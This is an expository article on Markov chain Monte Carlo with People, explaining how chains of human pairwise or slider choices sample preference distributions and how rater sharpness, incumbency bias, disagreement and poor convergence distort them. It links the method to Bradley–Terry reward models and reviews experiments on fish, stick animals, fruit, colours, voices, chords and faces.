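# Markov chain Monte Carlo with human raters: what chains of judgements reveal about preferences over AI outputs, and how raters bias them

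## How raters' choices can draw samples from a preference distribution

Markov chain Monte Carlo with People is an experimental method from cognitive psychology that turns a series of simple human choices into a sampling algorithm. A person sees two items, usually one and a slightly altered version of it, and picks whichever better fits a description such as "a happy face". A computer then alters the chosen item to make the pair for the next choice. If people choose according to a particular probability rule, the chosen items over a long run form a sample from the distribution they associate with the description, so good examples appear often and poor ones rarely. Sanborn and Griffiths introduced the method in 2007 in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* and tested it on volunteers they had trained to recognise fish of certain sizes.

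Developers usually train AI systems on human preferences by asking people to compare pairs of outputs and fitting a model to their answers. That model uses the same probability rule that makes the sampling method work, so anything that breaks the sampler is also relevant to preference data. Below, a rater is a person who judges candidates, and a candidate is any output or stimulus being judged.

### From comparisons to scores

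Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a language model that already produces usable text, the reference model. Raters see two of its outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. In the standard formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) summarises, developers use these marks to train a reward model, typically a neural network that assigns each output x a number R(x). The gap between two numbers has to predict the choice:

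P(rater picks y over x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(y) − R(x)))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the better output a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Maximum likelihood training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60 raters out of 100 prefer answer A to answer B and there is no other evidence, the best fit puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. Developers then train the language model to earn high reward while penalising it for straying from the reference model. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) write the ideal result as the reference model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by e^R, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

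Writing f(x) for e^R(x) puts the choice formula in an older form:

P(rater picks y over x) = f(y) / (f(x) + f(y))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom implying that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer, so psychologists call it the Luce choice rule.

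A reward model gives a score f(x) to any output x, but developers may also want to know what acceptable answers to a prompt typically look like, how much they vary, and whether they fall into separate clusters. In principle, the scores are enough to work this out, because dividing each f(x) by the sum of f over all outputs gives a probability distribution. But nobody can compute that sum over every possible paragraph of English, and a fitted score is least trustworthy for outputs unlike any that raters compared.

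Sampling avoids computing the sum. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, interpret the peaks of a sampled distribution as the prototypes that a judge endorses for a description, and its spread as the variation that the judge tolerates. Their judges were AI models comparing images, but the same interpretation applies to people. A chain is also more efficient than a fixed list of items because it uses earlier choices to decide what to show next. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, point out that when the good examples occupy a small part of a large space, most items in a list drawn up beforehand will fall outside that part.

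### A chain on two outputs

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose f(A) = 0.6 and f(B) = 0.4. The state of the chain is the current answer. At every step a computer proposes the other answer, and an acceptance rule determines whether the chain moves to it. Under the Barker rule, which A. A. Barker published in a 1965 paper on plasma physics, the chain moves from x to a proposed y with probability f(y) / (f(x) + f(y)). Here it moves from A to B with probability 0.4 and from B to A with probability 0.6.

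If 1,000 such chains run side by side, with 600 at A and 400 at B, then in the next step 40% of the 600 move to B, which is 240 chains, and 60% of the 400 move to A, which is also 240. The split therefore stays at 600 to 400. This unchanging split is the stationary distribution, and any single chain spends 60% of its time at A in the long run.

The calculation used only the ratio of the two values, so scores of 6 and 4 would have given the same result. The sum over all outputs, which is impossible to compute, therefore cancels out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this cancellation as the reason for using the algorithm, but notes the drawback that successive samples are not independent, so a long run may carry only as much information as a much smaller number of independent draws.

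The chain in the example reaches its 60/40 split after one step, which is unusually fast. Suppose the computer proposes the other answer only half the time and otherwise leaves the state alone. The chance of moving from A to B falls to 0.2 and from B to A to 0.3. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) show in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that in any two-state chain, the long-run share of the first state is the chance of moving into it from the other state divided by the sum of the two moving chances. A's share is therefore 0.3/0.5, still 60%. But a chain that starts at B has a 30% chance of being at A after one step, then 45%, then 52.5%, then 56.25%, with the gap to 60% halving each time. Researchers discard the samples from this early period, which they call the burn-in.

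With more than two candidates the computer needs a rule for choosing what to propose. This is the proposal distribution, q(y|x), the probability of proposing y when the chain is at x. The cancelling flows generalise to a condition called detailed balance. For every pair x and y,

f(x) · q(y|x) · P(accept y at x) = f(y) · q(x|y) · P(accept x at y)

The left side is the flow of chains from x to y when the chains are distributed in proportion to f, and the right side is the flow back. If the two sides are equal for every pair, each candidate's share of the chains stays the same, so f, rescaled to sum to one, is a stationary distribution. Detailed balance is sufficient for stationarity but not necessary. For the chain to converge to this distribution from any starting point, it must also be able to reach every candidate from every other, and it must not cycle through them with a fixed period.

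### A person in place of the acceptance rule

The step from algorithm to experiment is now short. Let a rater see the current candidate x and the proposal y, and let the rater's choice become the next state. If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing y is f(y) / (f(x) + f(y)), which is the Barker rule. The traffic from x to y is then

f(x) · q(y|x) · f(y) / (f(x) + f(y))

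Swapping x and y everywhere gives the traffic in the other direction. The swap does not change the product f(x) · f(y) or the sum f(x) + f(y). If the proposals are symmetric, meaning that q(y|x) = q(x|y), it does not change the proposal probability either, so the traffic is equal in both directions and detailed balance holds. The chain therefore samples from f without the rater having to know or state a probability.

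Cherep and colleagues state that the Barker acceptance probability "is exactly the BT comparison probability", where BT stands for Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues reach the same identity through the example of pub pool, where the winner stays on the table. If challengers come up at random and each game follows the Bradley–Terry model, the share of time a player spends as champion is proportional to that player's strength.

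The Metropolis rule, which is better known than Barker's, would also work. It always accepts a better candidate and accepts a worse one with probability f(y)/f(x). In the example, it accepts a move from B to A every time and a move from A to B two times in three, so the chain again spends 60% of its time at A. In one standard comparison, the Metropolis rule gives less variable estimates from the same number of steps. Sanborn and colleagues use Barker's rule because people plausibly choose that way. In experiments going back to the 1950s, the ratio rule fits choices between two stimuli well. It does not seem to extend well to choices among more than two, which is a reason to have raters compare only pairs.

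### Raters who are sharper than the rule

Real raters can be more consistent than the formula allows. Someone who thinks A somewhat better than B may pick A nearly always, when the rule has them doing so 60% of the time. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for this with an exponent, γ, here called the rater's sharpness:

P(rater picks y over x) = f(y)^γ / (f(x)^γ + f(y)^γ)

The earlier proof still applies, because the rater follows the Barker rule for g(x) = f(x)^γ. The chain therefore samples from a distribution proportional to f raised to the power γ. At γ = 1, the two-answer chain spends 60% of its time at A. This rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, at γ = 2 and to 88% at γ = 5. At γ = 0, the rater chooses either answer with equal probability, so the chain divides its time equally. In the limit as γ grows, the rater always picks the better answer, so the chain moves to A and stays there.

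Choices alone cannot separate f from γ. A rater with values 0.6 and 0.4 and a sharpness of 2 makes each choice with the same probability as a rater with values 0.69 and 0.31 and a sharpness of 1. Choices do show the order of the candidates and the location of the peaks, but not the spread of f. If f is a bell curve, raters with γ = 4 produce a bell curve with the same centre and half the width. Reward models are also affected. A reward model fitted to raters of sharpness γ learns γ · log f, up to a constant, so if every rater's sharpness doubled, all the reward gaps would double even if preferences stayed the same.

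### Why a person might choose this way

The proof requires raters' choices to follow the formula. There are two accounts of why they would, and the randomness in people's choices means something different in each.

In the first account the rater is a Bayesian. Sanborn and Griffiths imagine telling someone that one of two objects, x and y, comes from a category c and the other from somewhere else. Either y is the category member and x is the stray, or the reverse. Let p(y|c) be the probability of object y within the category and s(y) its probability among strays. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of

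p(y|c) · s(x) / (p(y|c) · s(x) + p(x|c) · s(y))

If both objects are about equally likely as strays, s cancels and leaves p(y|c) / (p(y|c) + p(x|c)), which is the Barker rule with the category distribution as f. The rater must then choose y with this probability, whereas a rater trying to be right as often as possible would always pick the likelier object. Psychologists call choosing in proportion to the probabilities probability matching. They often observe it, although motivated participants tend to choose more deterministically.

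With AI outputs, s may not cancel. Sanborn and colleagues justify the cancellation partly by arguing that a narrow proposal distribution makes the two objects similar, and so about equally likely as strays. But two answers that a language model wrote independently can be very different. If s does not cancel, the formula keeps the Barker form, with p(x|c)/s(x) in place of f. Suppose the category probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the rater thinks A is twice as common as B among bad answers. The chain then spends 43% of its time at A and 57% at B, which reverses their order.

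Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, raise two other objections. The Bayesian story makes sense only for categories, and pleasantness, say, is a matter of degree. And probability matching is a suboptimal strategy, so a convincing theory ought to explain where it comes from. Their alternative is a rater who always picks the option that seems better at that moment, but whose impressions are noisy. The impression of candidate x is U(x) = ℓ(x) + n(x), where ℓ is the rater's settled valuation and n is random noise, drawn afresh and independently for each candidate. The rater chooses y whenever U(y) > U(x), which happens when the difference between the two noise terms is smaller than ℓ(y) − ℓ(x). If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, with scale 1/γ, the difference between two such terms follows a logistic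 distribution, and so

P(rater picks y over x) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(ℓ(y) − ℓ(x)))

This is the sharpness formula with f = e^ℓ. Less noise means a higher γ. The Gumbel distribution is used for convenience, because it resembles the normal curve and gives a simple formula. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

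The second account is more plausible for people comparing chatbot answers and requires less of them, but it also makes the samples less meaningful. If a chain spends 40% of its time at B, that reflects how strongly a Bayesian rater believes B belongs to the category, but only how often a noisy rater mistook B for the better answer. Without noise, the chain would stay at the single best output forever, even if the rater thought the runner-up almost as good. Interpreting the spread of a chain as the variety raters tolerate, as Cherep and colleagues do, is therefore safest when γ can be estimated independently.

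### Two things called a prior

Papers in this field often describe such chains as recovering people's "priors". The word covers two different objects.

Under the Bayesian account, a choice chain built on a question about category membership samples from p(output | acceptable), the probability that an answer would be this one, given that it is acceptable. If raters hold this distribution in common before they see any candidates, it is their shared prior. It differs from p(acceptable | output), the probability that a given answer is acceptable. An explanation of mortgage rates written as a flawless sonnet might well be acceptable, but hardly anyone told to expect an acceptable explanation would expect a sonnet. In preference training, raters judge which answer is better, and the chain samples in proportion to e^γℓ, which need not represent anyone's beliefs. Harrison and colleagues suggest that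 ℓ may equal the log of the category probability, but only for category tasks. For a criterion like pleasantness, they say only that the chain visits regions in proportion to their exponentiated utility.

A chain of people can also sample from a prior, as in iterated learning, where each person learns from the previous person's answers and produces answers for the next. Griffiths and Kalish analysed this process as a model of how languages change. Each learner starts with a prior p(h) over hypotheses about what produced the data, combines it with the observed data d by Bayes' rule, and draws a hypothesis h at random from the posterior p(h|d). The learner then uses h to generate data for the next learner. If one learner's hypothesis has distribution p(h), the data passed on have the distribution p(d) that the next learner would expect before seeing anything. Averaging p(h|d) over p(d) gives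 back p(h), so the prior is the chain's stationary distribution.

A small case shows how this differs from choosing. Suppose two hypotheses have prior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and each generates its own characteristic signal 90% of the time and the other's signal 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner whose predecessor held the second hypothesis adopts the first with probability 0.222, while the reverse switch has probability 0.148. The long-run share of the first hypothesis is therefore 0.222/(0.222 + 0.148), or 60%, which matches its prior. The chain reaches this share without any learner comparing two options or judging whether one is acceptable, because the signals leave room for doubt and every learner resolves that doubt using the same prior.

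Griffiths and Kalish accordingly describe this prior as the amount of evidence that a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. They warn against treating it as innate, because it combines past experience, limits on memory and everything else that makes some ideas easier to learn. An iterated-learning chain concerns what people fall back on when they have little evidence, which can differ from the outputs they endorse in a choice chain. For example, someone might readily use a phrasing that they would never pick out as good.

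### What has to hold for the chain to sample from f

The proof requires that all the choices reflect one shared f and that no choice depends on earlier trials. It also requires that proposals are symmetric, that the choice rule stays the same throughout, and that the chain runs for enough steps.

In a within-rater chain, one person makes every choice, so the choices automatically share the same f. In an across-rater chain, each choice comes from a different person, so the raters need to agree, or at least differ only in ways that behave like independent noise. If they disagree in other ways, there may be no f that fits their choices. Suppose that two thirds of raters prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C, which can happen even when every individual's ranking is consistent. Koriyama and Liang point out that no single reward can represent such a cycle. If a chain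 run on these raters proposes each of the other two answers with equal probability, it still settles into a stable distribution. By symmetry, it spends a third of its time on each answer, just as it would if nobody had any preference. The cycle shows only in the direction of the moves, which go from A to B, B to C and C to A more often than the reverse.

Memory is the main weakness of within-rater chains, because the same person keeps seeing similar candidates. Sanborn and colleagues model a rater who ignores the candidates on some fraction of trials. If the rater keeps the current candidate on those trials, every move becomes less frequent by the same factor, so the chain slows down, as in the earlier two-answer example, but its stationary distribution stays the same. Automatically taking the new candidate does more harm. If the rater does this on half the trials, the two-answer chain spends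 53% of its time at A when it should spend 60%. In simulations with a two-peaked distribution, the peaks stayed roughly in place but the spread around them grew.

Symmetric proposals are easy to arrange when a candidate is a point on a few numerical scales, except near the edges of the permitted range. Cutting off proposals that fall outside the range and rescaling the rest breaks the symmetry, so Sanborn and colleagues let the computer propose out-of-range points and reject them automatically. Text has no obvious symmetric proposal. A language model asked to vary an answer may well turn clumsy phrases into smooth ones more often than the reverse, and this bias can outweigh the raters' preferences. If a model proposes A nine times in ten whatever the current state, and raters favour A by only 0.6 to 0.4, the chain spends 93% of its time at A.

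Raters must also apply the same rule throughout the experiment. If their standards shift, perhaps because of the candidates they have seen, the pooled samples mix several distributions and may not match the preferences anyone held at any point.

There are few theoretical guarantees about how many steps a chain needs to converge. Researchers mostly start several chains in different places and wait until they can no longer tell them apart. The hardest case has two good regions with a bad one between them, such as red apples and green apples with unconvincing in-between colours. A chain that moves in small steps has to cross the bad region, and sharp raters make a crossing much less likely. If the middle scores a tenth as high as the peaks, a rater with γ = 1 accepts the step down about once in 11 trials. A rater with γ = 3 accepts it about once in 1,000, so a chain of a few hundred choices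 would probably never find the other colour.

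## Fish and animal shapes: recovering a distribution known in advance

A chain of choices about apples is hard to check because nobody knows beforehand what distribution a person associates with the word. Sanborn and Griffiths avoided this problem by teaching people a distribution in the laboratory and then testing whether the chain recovered it.

### The fish task

The candidates were drawings of fish, all 9.1 cm long, which differed only in height. Raters learned to tell ocean fish from farm fish. Ocean fish were equally likely to have any height from 2.63 to 5.76 cm. The heights of farm fish followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and raters were told that these fish all ate the same amount and so grew to similar sizes. Each rater learned one of four versions of the farm, which combined an average height of 3.66 or 4.72 cm with a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm.

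A session took 35 minutes and began with 120 training trials. On each, the rater saw one fish, guessed where it came from and learned whether the guess was right. Then blocks of 60 choice trials alternated with blocks of 60 training trials until the rater had made 240 choices. On a choice trial, two fish appeared and the rater had to say which came from the farm. Neither fish did, because one was the current state of a chain and the other was a proposal the computer made by changing the current height by a small random amount.

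Each rater worked on three chains at once, making 80 choices in each. The chains started at 2.63, 4.20 and 5.76 cm, the bottom, middle and top of the training range. Starting points this far apart make it easier to see the burn-in, the early period when a chain's states mostly reflect where it began. Most raters' chains first crossed after about 20 trials, so Sanborn and Griffiths discarded the first 20 states of every chain and pooled the remaining 60, which left 180 per rater.

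Raters who had learned the higher average produced chains with higher averages (t(38) = 7.36, p < 0.001), and the chain averages were close to the true ones. Raters who had learned the wider distribution produced more spread-out chains (t(38) = 2.01, p < 0.05), but this evidence is much weaker. Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. That is reasonable when the prediction is made first, but a two-tailed test of the spread would have just missed the usual 5% threshold.

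The tests handle correlated samples properly. Sanborn and Griffiths calculated one average and one standard deviation for each rater and compared those, which makes 40 observations. Raters accepted only 38% to 45% of proposals, so more than half the states in a chain repeat the previous fish, and most of the others differ from it by a few millimetres. The 180 states from one rater therefore carry much less information than 180 independent draws, and treating all 7,200 states as independent would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

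### Why the recovered spread was too wide

The standard deviations of the chains tended to be larger than those raters had learned. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest two possible reasons. One is that raters had a sharpness below 1, meaning they chose more randomly than the Barker rule requires. A sharpness of 0.5 would widen every bell curve by 41%. The other is that raters misjudged the heights on the screen. Perceptual error roughly adds its own variance to that of the category, so it matters most when the category is narrow. An error of 2 mm would raise a standard deviation of 1.3 mm to 2.4 mm, but one of 3.9 mm to only 4.4 mm.

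Sanborn and colleagues favour perceptual error because of another fish experiment, the first of four in their 2010 paper (the one above is the second). There, all raters learned a single farm distribution with a standard deviation of 3.9 mm, and the chains recovered both its average and its spread without significant error. Low sharpness should have widened the recovered distribution in this experiment too.

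The argument is reasonable, but an incomplete burn-in could produce the same pattern. In the four-farm experiment, the proposals had a standard deviation of 2.2 mm, and a chain that started at the top of the range had to travel 21 mm to reach the lower average. Even a rater who always picked the fish nearer that average would have needed about 20 trials. Real raters are less consistent, so some chains may not have reached it when the researchers started keeping states. In the single-farm experiment, the steps were nearly twice as large and the longest distance was about 16 mm, so the same 20-trial burn-in was more likely to be long enough.

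The single-farm experiment also compared three questions: which fish came from the farm, which was a better example of a farm fish, and which was more likely to have come from the farm. The chains matched the training distribution about equally well for all three. But each question had at most 12 raters, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Raters whose chains never crossed

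Sanborn and Griffiths recruited 50 people for the four-farm experiment and analysed 40. They excluded one person who did not finish, one with a chain that reached the edge of the permitted range, and eight who had at least one chain that crossed none of the others.

Excluding raters whose chains did not cross removes the people for whom the method visibly failed. The results therefore describe only raters whose chains crossed, and they overstate how reliably the method works on a newly recruited person. Eight failures in 50 is a lot when the candidates vary in only one dimension and raters learned the category minutes earlier. Some of the eight may only have needed more trials, and others may never have learned the farm distribution, but the crossing rule cannot distinguish these cases.

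Still, the exclusions are unlikely to explain the main result. The exclusion rule does not depend on what a rater learned and treats chains that meet at 3.7 cm the same as chains that meet at 4.7 cm, so it has no obvious way of creating the difference between the groups. Its effect on the spread is less clear, because raters who choose erratically can also produce chains that meet by chance.

A cleaner approach is to exclude raters for reasons unrelated to their chains. Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo*, mixed in 40 pairs of photographs with an obvious answer and required raters to get at least 27 right, compared with an average of 20 for someone guessing.

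Crossing is also a lenient test of convergence, because a chain drifting upwards may well cross one drifting downwards before either has settled. Sanborn and Griffiths acknowledge that crossing is necessary but not sufficient. The usual modern check is the R-hat statistic, which divides the spread of all the chains pooled together by the typical spread within a single chain. It is close to 1 when the chains cover the same region. Researchers now cut each chain in half before calculating R-hat, so that drift within a chain also raises it.

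Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size (the equivalent number of independent draws) above 400. They intend these as first checks for chains run on computers, which can easily produce many thousands of states. The effective sample size for a fish rater with 180 correlated states would be far below 400.

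### Hiding the current candidate

The two fish had no labels, and the computer put the current one on the left or the right at random. This matters because people may favour a candidate simply for having won last time.

Suppose output A is four times as acceptable as output B, and raters multiply the incumbent's odds by 3. When A is the incumbent, the odds in its favour are 12 to 1, so the chain moves to B with probability 1/13. When B is the incumbent, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of A, so the chain moves to A with probability 4/7. The long-run ratio of A to B is 4/7 divided by 1/13, or about 7.4 to 1, instead of the correct 4 to 1.

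A bonus available to both outputs helps the better one more. It cuts A's chance of losing as incumbent from 1/5 to 1/13, a factor of 2.6, but cuts B's from 4/5 to 4/7, a factor of only 1.4. As the bonus grows, the ratio of the chain's time on A to its time on B approaches 16 to 1, the ratio that unbiased raters with a sharpness of 2 would produce. In a chain that moves by small steps, tripling the incumbent's odds has nearly the same effect as a sharpness of 1.5 and would make a bell curve about 18% too narrow.

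By contrast, raters who keep the current candidate on a fixed share of trials, without looking at the proposal, only slow the chain down, and the ratio stays at 4 to 1. Sanborn and colleagues' reassuring result about raters who stick with the current candidate applies only when the chance of ignoring the proposal does not depend on how good the candidates are.

Placing the candidates at random also reduces the error from a rater's preference for one side of the screen. If the incumbent always appeared on the left, a rater who tripled the odds of the left-hand candidate would produce the same 7.4 to 1 ratio. With random placement, this rater picks A over B about 75% of the time, and the ratio is about 3 to 1. The preference still causes an error, but it is smaller and has the same effect as lower sharpness.

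Raters can also recognise the incumbent, and may grow attached to it or tired of it. Sanborn and colleagues recommend interleaving several chains, preferably from different categories, so that raters do not keep seeing the same candidate on consecutive trials.

Repeated choices can also change the category a rater has in mind. In a pilot study with all the training at the start, one rater's chains converged and then moved up and down together, as if the rater's idea of a farm fish were shifting. Comparing the chains would not have revealed the problem, since they agreed. The researchers then spread the training through the session and did not see the pattern again. This remedy is available only when there is a right answer to remind raters of.

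### Animals in nine dimensions

The third experiment in the 2010 paper used categories raters already had: giraffes, horses, cats and dogs. The candidates were stick figures defined by nine numbers, such as neck length, head length and tail angle. Eight raters each spent five to seven and a half hours on the task. They worked on one animal per session and made 999 choices, split between three chains. The researchers judged by eye when the chains had come to overlap and discarded the first 250 states of each.

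The good examples occupied a tiny part of the space. For an average rater, each animal's samples filled between 0.002% and 0.006% of it. A list of random stick figures would need roughly 17,000 to 50,000 entries to include one from such a region.

Nobody had taught the raters these categories, so there was no known distribution to compare the results with. Sanborn and colleagues instead compared the average giraffe, horse, cat and dog from the chains with averages from a standard labelling task, in which the same raters saw 1,000 single figures and labelled each as one of the four animals. They asked 80 new people which average looked more like the animal. The chains' average won 99% of the votes for giraffes, 73% for horses and 69% for dogs, but only 25% for cats.

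The comparison between the two methods was somewhat uneven because the labelling task used a narrower range of shapes, taken from an earlier study. Only 0.4% of the chain samples fell inside that range, so the labelling averages were unlikely to fall where most of the chain samples were. When the researchers used the chain samples to predict how each rater would label single figures, they were right only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. They suggest that this was partly because so few chain samples fell in the range that the labelling task covered.

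Intara and Gureckis (2025), in *Estimating Intuitive Physical Parameters Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, have since used the method to study intuitions about physics. Their raters chose which of two simulated scenes looked more natural, and the chain moved through different physical laws. The true law is known, but if the chain settles on a different one, the raters' intuition might be mistaken or the chain might have failed.

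### Fruit chains that did not settle

In the fourth experiment, raters chose between coloured shapes that were meant to be apples, oranges or grapes. Six numbers controlled the shape and colour. Sanborn and colleagues wanted to know whether these categories have one peak or several, as they might if people think of red apples and green apples separately. To help the chains jump between peaks, the computer redrew either the whole shape or the whole colour at random in a fifth of its proposals.

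Even with 667 choices per chain, the chains did not mix well. Raters accepted between 2.5% and 15% of proposals, below the 20% to 40% that a common rule of thumb recommends for bell-shaped distributions. A very low rate usually means that the steps are too large. The samples formed clusters, but the experiment could not settle whether these reflected several peaks. When the researchers simulated three chains that had not yet converged, they got similar numbers of clusters from a category with a single peak.

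León-Villagrá, Otsubo and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Category Representations with Linked MCMC with people*, repeated the fruit experiment and measured how much information the chains contained. When one rater made all the choices, a chain of 667 choices held about as much information as 11 independent draws for each of the six numbers. A version of R-hat that considers all six together averaged 1.89. Eleven draws locate the average of a bell curve to within about 0.3 standard deviations, which may be good enough for estimating the typical size of an orange but is far too few draws to show how many kinds of apple a person has in mind. Raters spent about three hours each on the task.

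Sanborn and colleagues propose changing the raters' sharpness as one remedy, but did not try it. Chains run by less sharp raters cross between peaks more easily, and could occasionally swap states with chains run by sharper raters. Instructions or payments might make people more or less selective.

In *Recovering individual mental representations of facial affect* (2024), Yan, Chater and colleagues consider the ordinary method too slow for studying individuals, so they add a neural network that steers the chain away from less useful trials. The preprint *Quickly recovering comprehensive individual mental representations of facial affect* reports an experiment with 90 people in which chains with such a network converged in about 10 minutes. Harrison and colleagues attribute the slowness to the task, because a choice between two candidates provides little information and small steps explore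 slowly. Passing the chain from one rater to the next can divide the work, but only if the raters have similar preferences.

The 2007 and 2010 experiments do not test this, because they all used within-rater chains. The researchers had taught the fish raters in each group the same distribution. The fruit raters brought their own ideas, which may have differed. When they picked out the most similar fruits before the choice trials, most went mainly by colour, but one of the eight went mainly by shape.

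## Colours, voices, chords and faces: chains passed between strangers

Harrison and colleagues passed their chains from rater to rater in all but one experiment and replaced the choice between two candidates with a slider. They tried this method, Gibbs Sampling with People, on colours, emotional speech, musical chords and faces, in 25 experiments with 5,178 online participants.

### One slider at a time

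Suppose raters are looking for the colour that best matches the word "sunset". Three numbers describe each colour: its hue, its saturation (how vivid it is) and its lightness. A computer starts the chain at a random colour. The first rater gets a slider that changes only the hue, and moves it to the best match for "sunset". The computer keeps that hue and passes the colour to a second rater, whose slider changes only the saturation. A third rater sets the lightness, a fourth goes back to the hue, and so on. The colour after each adjustment is the next state of the chain.

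The theory extends the noisy-rater account of pairwise choices, with the same independent noise at every position of the slider. If there are m positions and the rater's settled valuation of the candidate at position i is ℓᵢ, then

P(rater stops at i) = e^(γℓᵢ) / (e^(γℓ₁) + … + e^(γℓₘ))

where γ is the rater's sharpness. With only two positions, this is the pairwise rule.

A Gibbs sampler redraws one coordinate at a time from its distribution given all the others. The slider formula is that conditional distribution when the full distribution is proportional to f^γ, with f = e^ℓ. Redrawing this way leaves the full distribution unchanged, as a small example shows. Suppose γ = 1 and f is 4 for dark red, 1 for dark yellow, 2 for light red and 3 for light yellow. Suppose also that 1,000 chains start in those proportions, with 400 at dark red, 100 at dark yellow, 200 at light red and 300 at light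 yellow. When raters set the hue, they make four fifths of the 500 dark colours red (400) and two fifths of the 500 light ones red (200), so all four counts stay the same. Setting the lightness preserves them for the same reason.

This method needs no proposal distribution, because the rater can reach any point on the slider. A chain can jump over a bad region that lies along one slider, but it can still get stuck when two good regions differ in several numbers and every intermediate point is bad.

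A slider also collects more information. A choice between two candidates provides at most one bit, while the 25-position slider in the speech experiment can provide up to 4.6 bits.

However, a slider requires a stronger assumption about raters, because it relies on the ratio rule for dozens of options at once, and that rule seems to fit best with only two. Neighbouring positions also look or sound alike, so someone who overrates one will probably overrate the next, and the noise is no longer independent. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. They also note that raters may not visit every position, but expect this to do little harm because people concentrate on the part of the slider with the good candidates.

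The four main studies had the following designs. In each, a separate group rated the candidates afterwards on a four-point scale.

| Study | Numbers describing a candidate | Raters building chains | Chains | Steps per chain | Raters checking the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 3 | 422 | 40 for each of three methods | 30 | 322 |
| Emotional speech | 7 | 110 | 220 | 21 | 161 |
| Pleasant chords | 2 | 134 | 50 | 40 | 168 |
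| Faces | 10 | 293 | 18 | 50 | 179 |

### Sliders against binary choices

The colour study compared three methods on eight words, such as "lavender", "eggshell" and "chocolate". In the first, 57 raters chose between pairs of colours. In the second, 53 raters used sliders. The third took 312 raters, because ten people set each slider and the computer passed on their average. Every method had five chains per word, starting from random colours.

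The slider chains reached well-matching colours sooner and got higher ratings than the binary chains, and averaging raised the ratings further. Many colours from the binary chains had little to do with the word.

Harrison and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the sliders' advantage. Slider trials take longer, but the slider chains were still ahead when the comparison allowed equal total time. The binary method's results could also depend on the typical size of a proposed change, which the original experiment set at a standard deviation of 30 units on each scale. The researchers tested values from 10 to 50 with another 153 raters. With small steps, chains often never reached the right kind of colour, and with large steps they could not refine it, so 30 was a reasonable compromise. The researchers also changed the wording of the question, asking a further 190 raters which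 colour was more typical of the category or more likely to come from it. They saw no difference in the results, though they compared them only by eye.

Averaging could have given good results even if the individual binary samples were poor. Averaging everything after the sixth step did help, but the results for chocolate, eggshell and lavender were still wrong. The ratings might also have favoured typical colours and penalised a method that explored more widely. To test this, the researchers had people rate 4,000 random colours and compared the pattern with each method's samples. The binary chains had peaks in the wrong places, including red for "grass" and blue for "lemon".

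These checks make it unlikely that the binary method did worse because of poorly chosen settings. But the chains were probably too short to settle on any distribution, so the checks don't show that the method settles on the wrong one. For example, a "lemon" chain might start at blue, 180 degrees from yellow on the hue circle. Neither of two blues looks like a lemon, so raters choose more or less at random. With a step size of 30 degrees and half the proposals accepted, 30 steps typically move the hue about 116 degrees, which is too little to reach yellow, whereas a rater with a hue slider sees yellow on the first trial.

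The experiment also changed two things at once, because the slider method both offers many positions and varies only one number at a time. Harrison and colleagues suggest that this may make candidates easier to compare. Nobody ran a control in which raters make binary choices between colours that differ in one number, with proposals from anywhere in that number's range. Cherep and colleagues later used that design with AI models as judges, but they did not compare it with sliders for human raters.

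### From sampling towards optimising

Combining several raters' answers at each step reduces noise and so raises the sharpness. In the limit of many raters, the chain stops sampling and instead optimises one coordinate at a time. Harrison and colleagues treat the number of raters per step as a way to move between sampling and optimisation.

The effect is easy to calculate for binary choices. Suppose five raters each favour output A over output B 60% of the time, independently, and the chain follows the majority. A gets exactly three votes with probability 34.6%, four with probability 25.9% and all five with probability 7.8%, so it wins 68% of the time. The odds in its favour rise from 1.5:1 to about 2.15:1. A single rater would need a sharpness of ln 2.15 / ln 1.5, or about 1.9, to produce the same odds. A chain on these two outputs would spend 68% of its time at A, even though each rater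 still favours A only 60% of the time.

The equivalent sharpness depends on how lopsided the preference is. It is about 2.0 when each rater favours A 80% of the time, and 2.2 at 90%. So with more than two outputs, no single value of γ matches majority voting exactly.

Averaging slider settings has a much larger effect than taking a majority vote. If raters' settings follow a bell curve, the average of five has a fifth of the variance, the same as if sharpness were five times as high. With ten raters, the factor is ten. A majority vote among ten, with ties broken at random, multiplies sharpness by only about 2.5 when preferences are mild. When another 302 raters built binary chains with ten votes per step, the ratings improved, but much less than they had when slider settings were averaged. The smaller effect of voting on sharpness probably explains much of this difference. Harrison and colleagues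 point out that ten votes still yield only one bit, because the chain either moves or stays.

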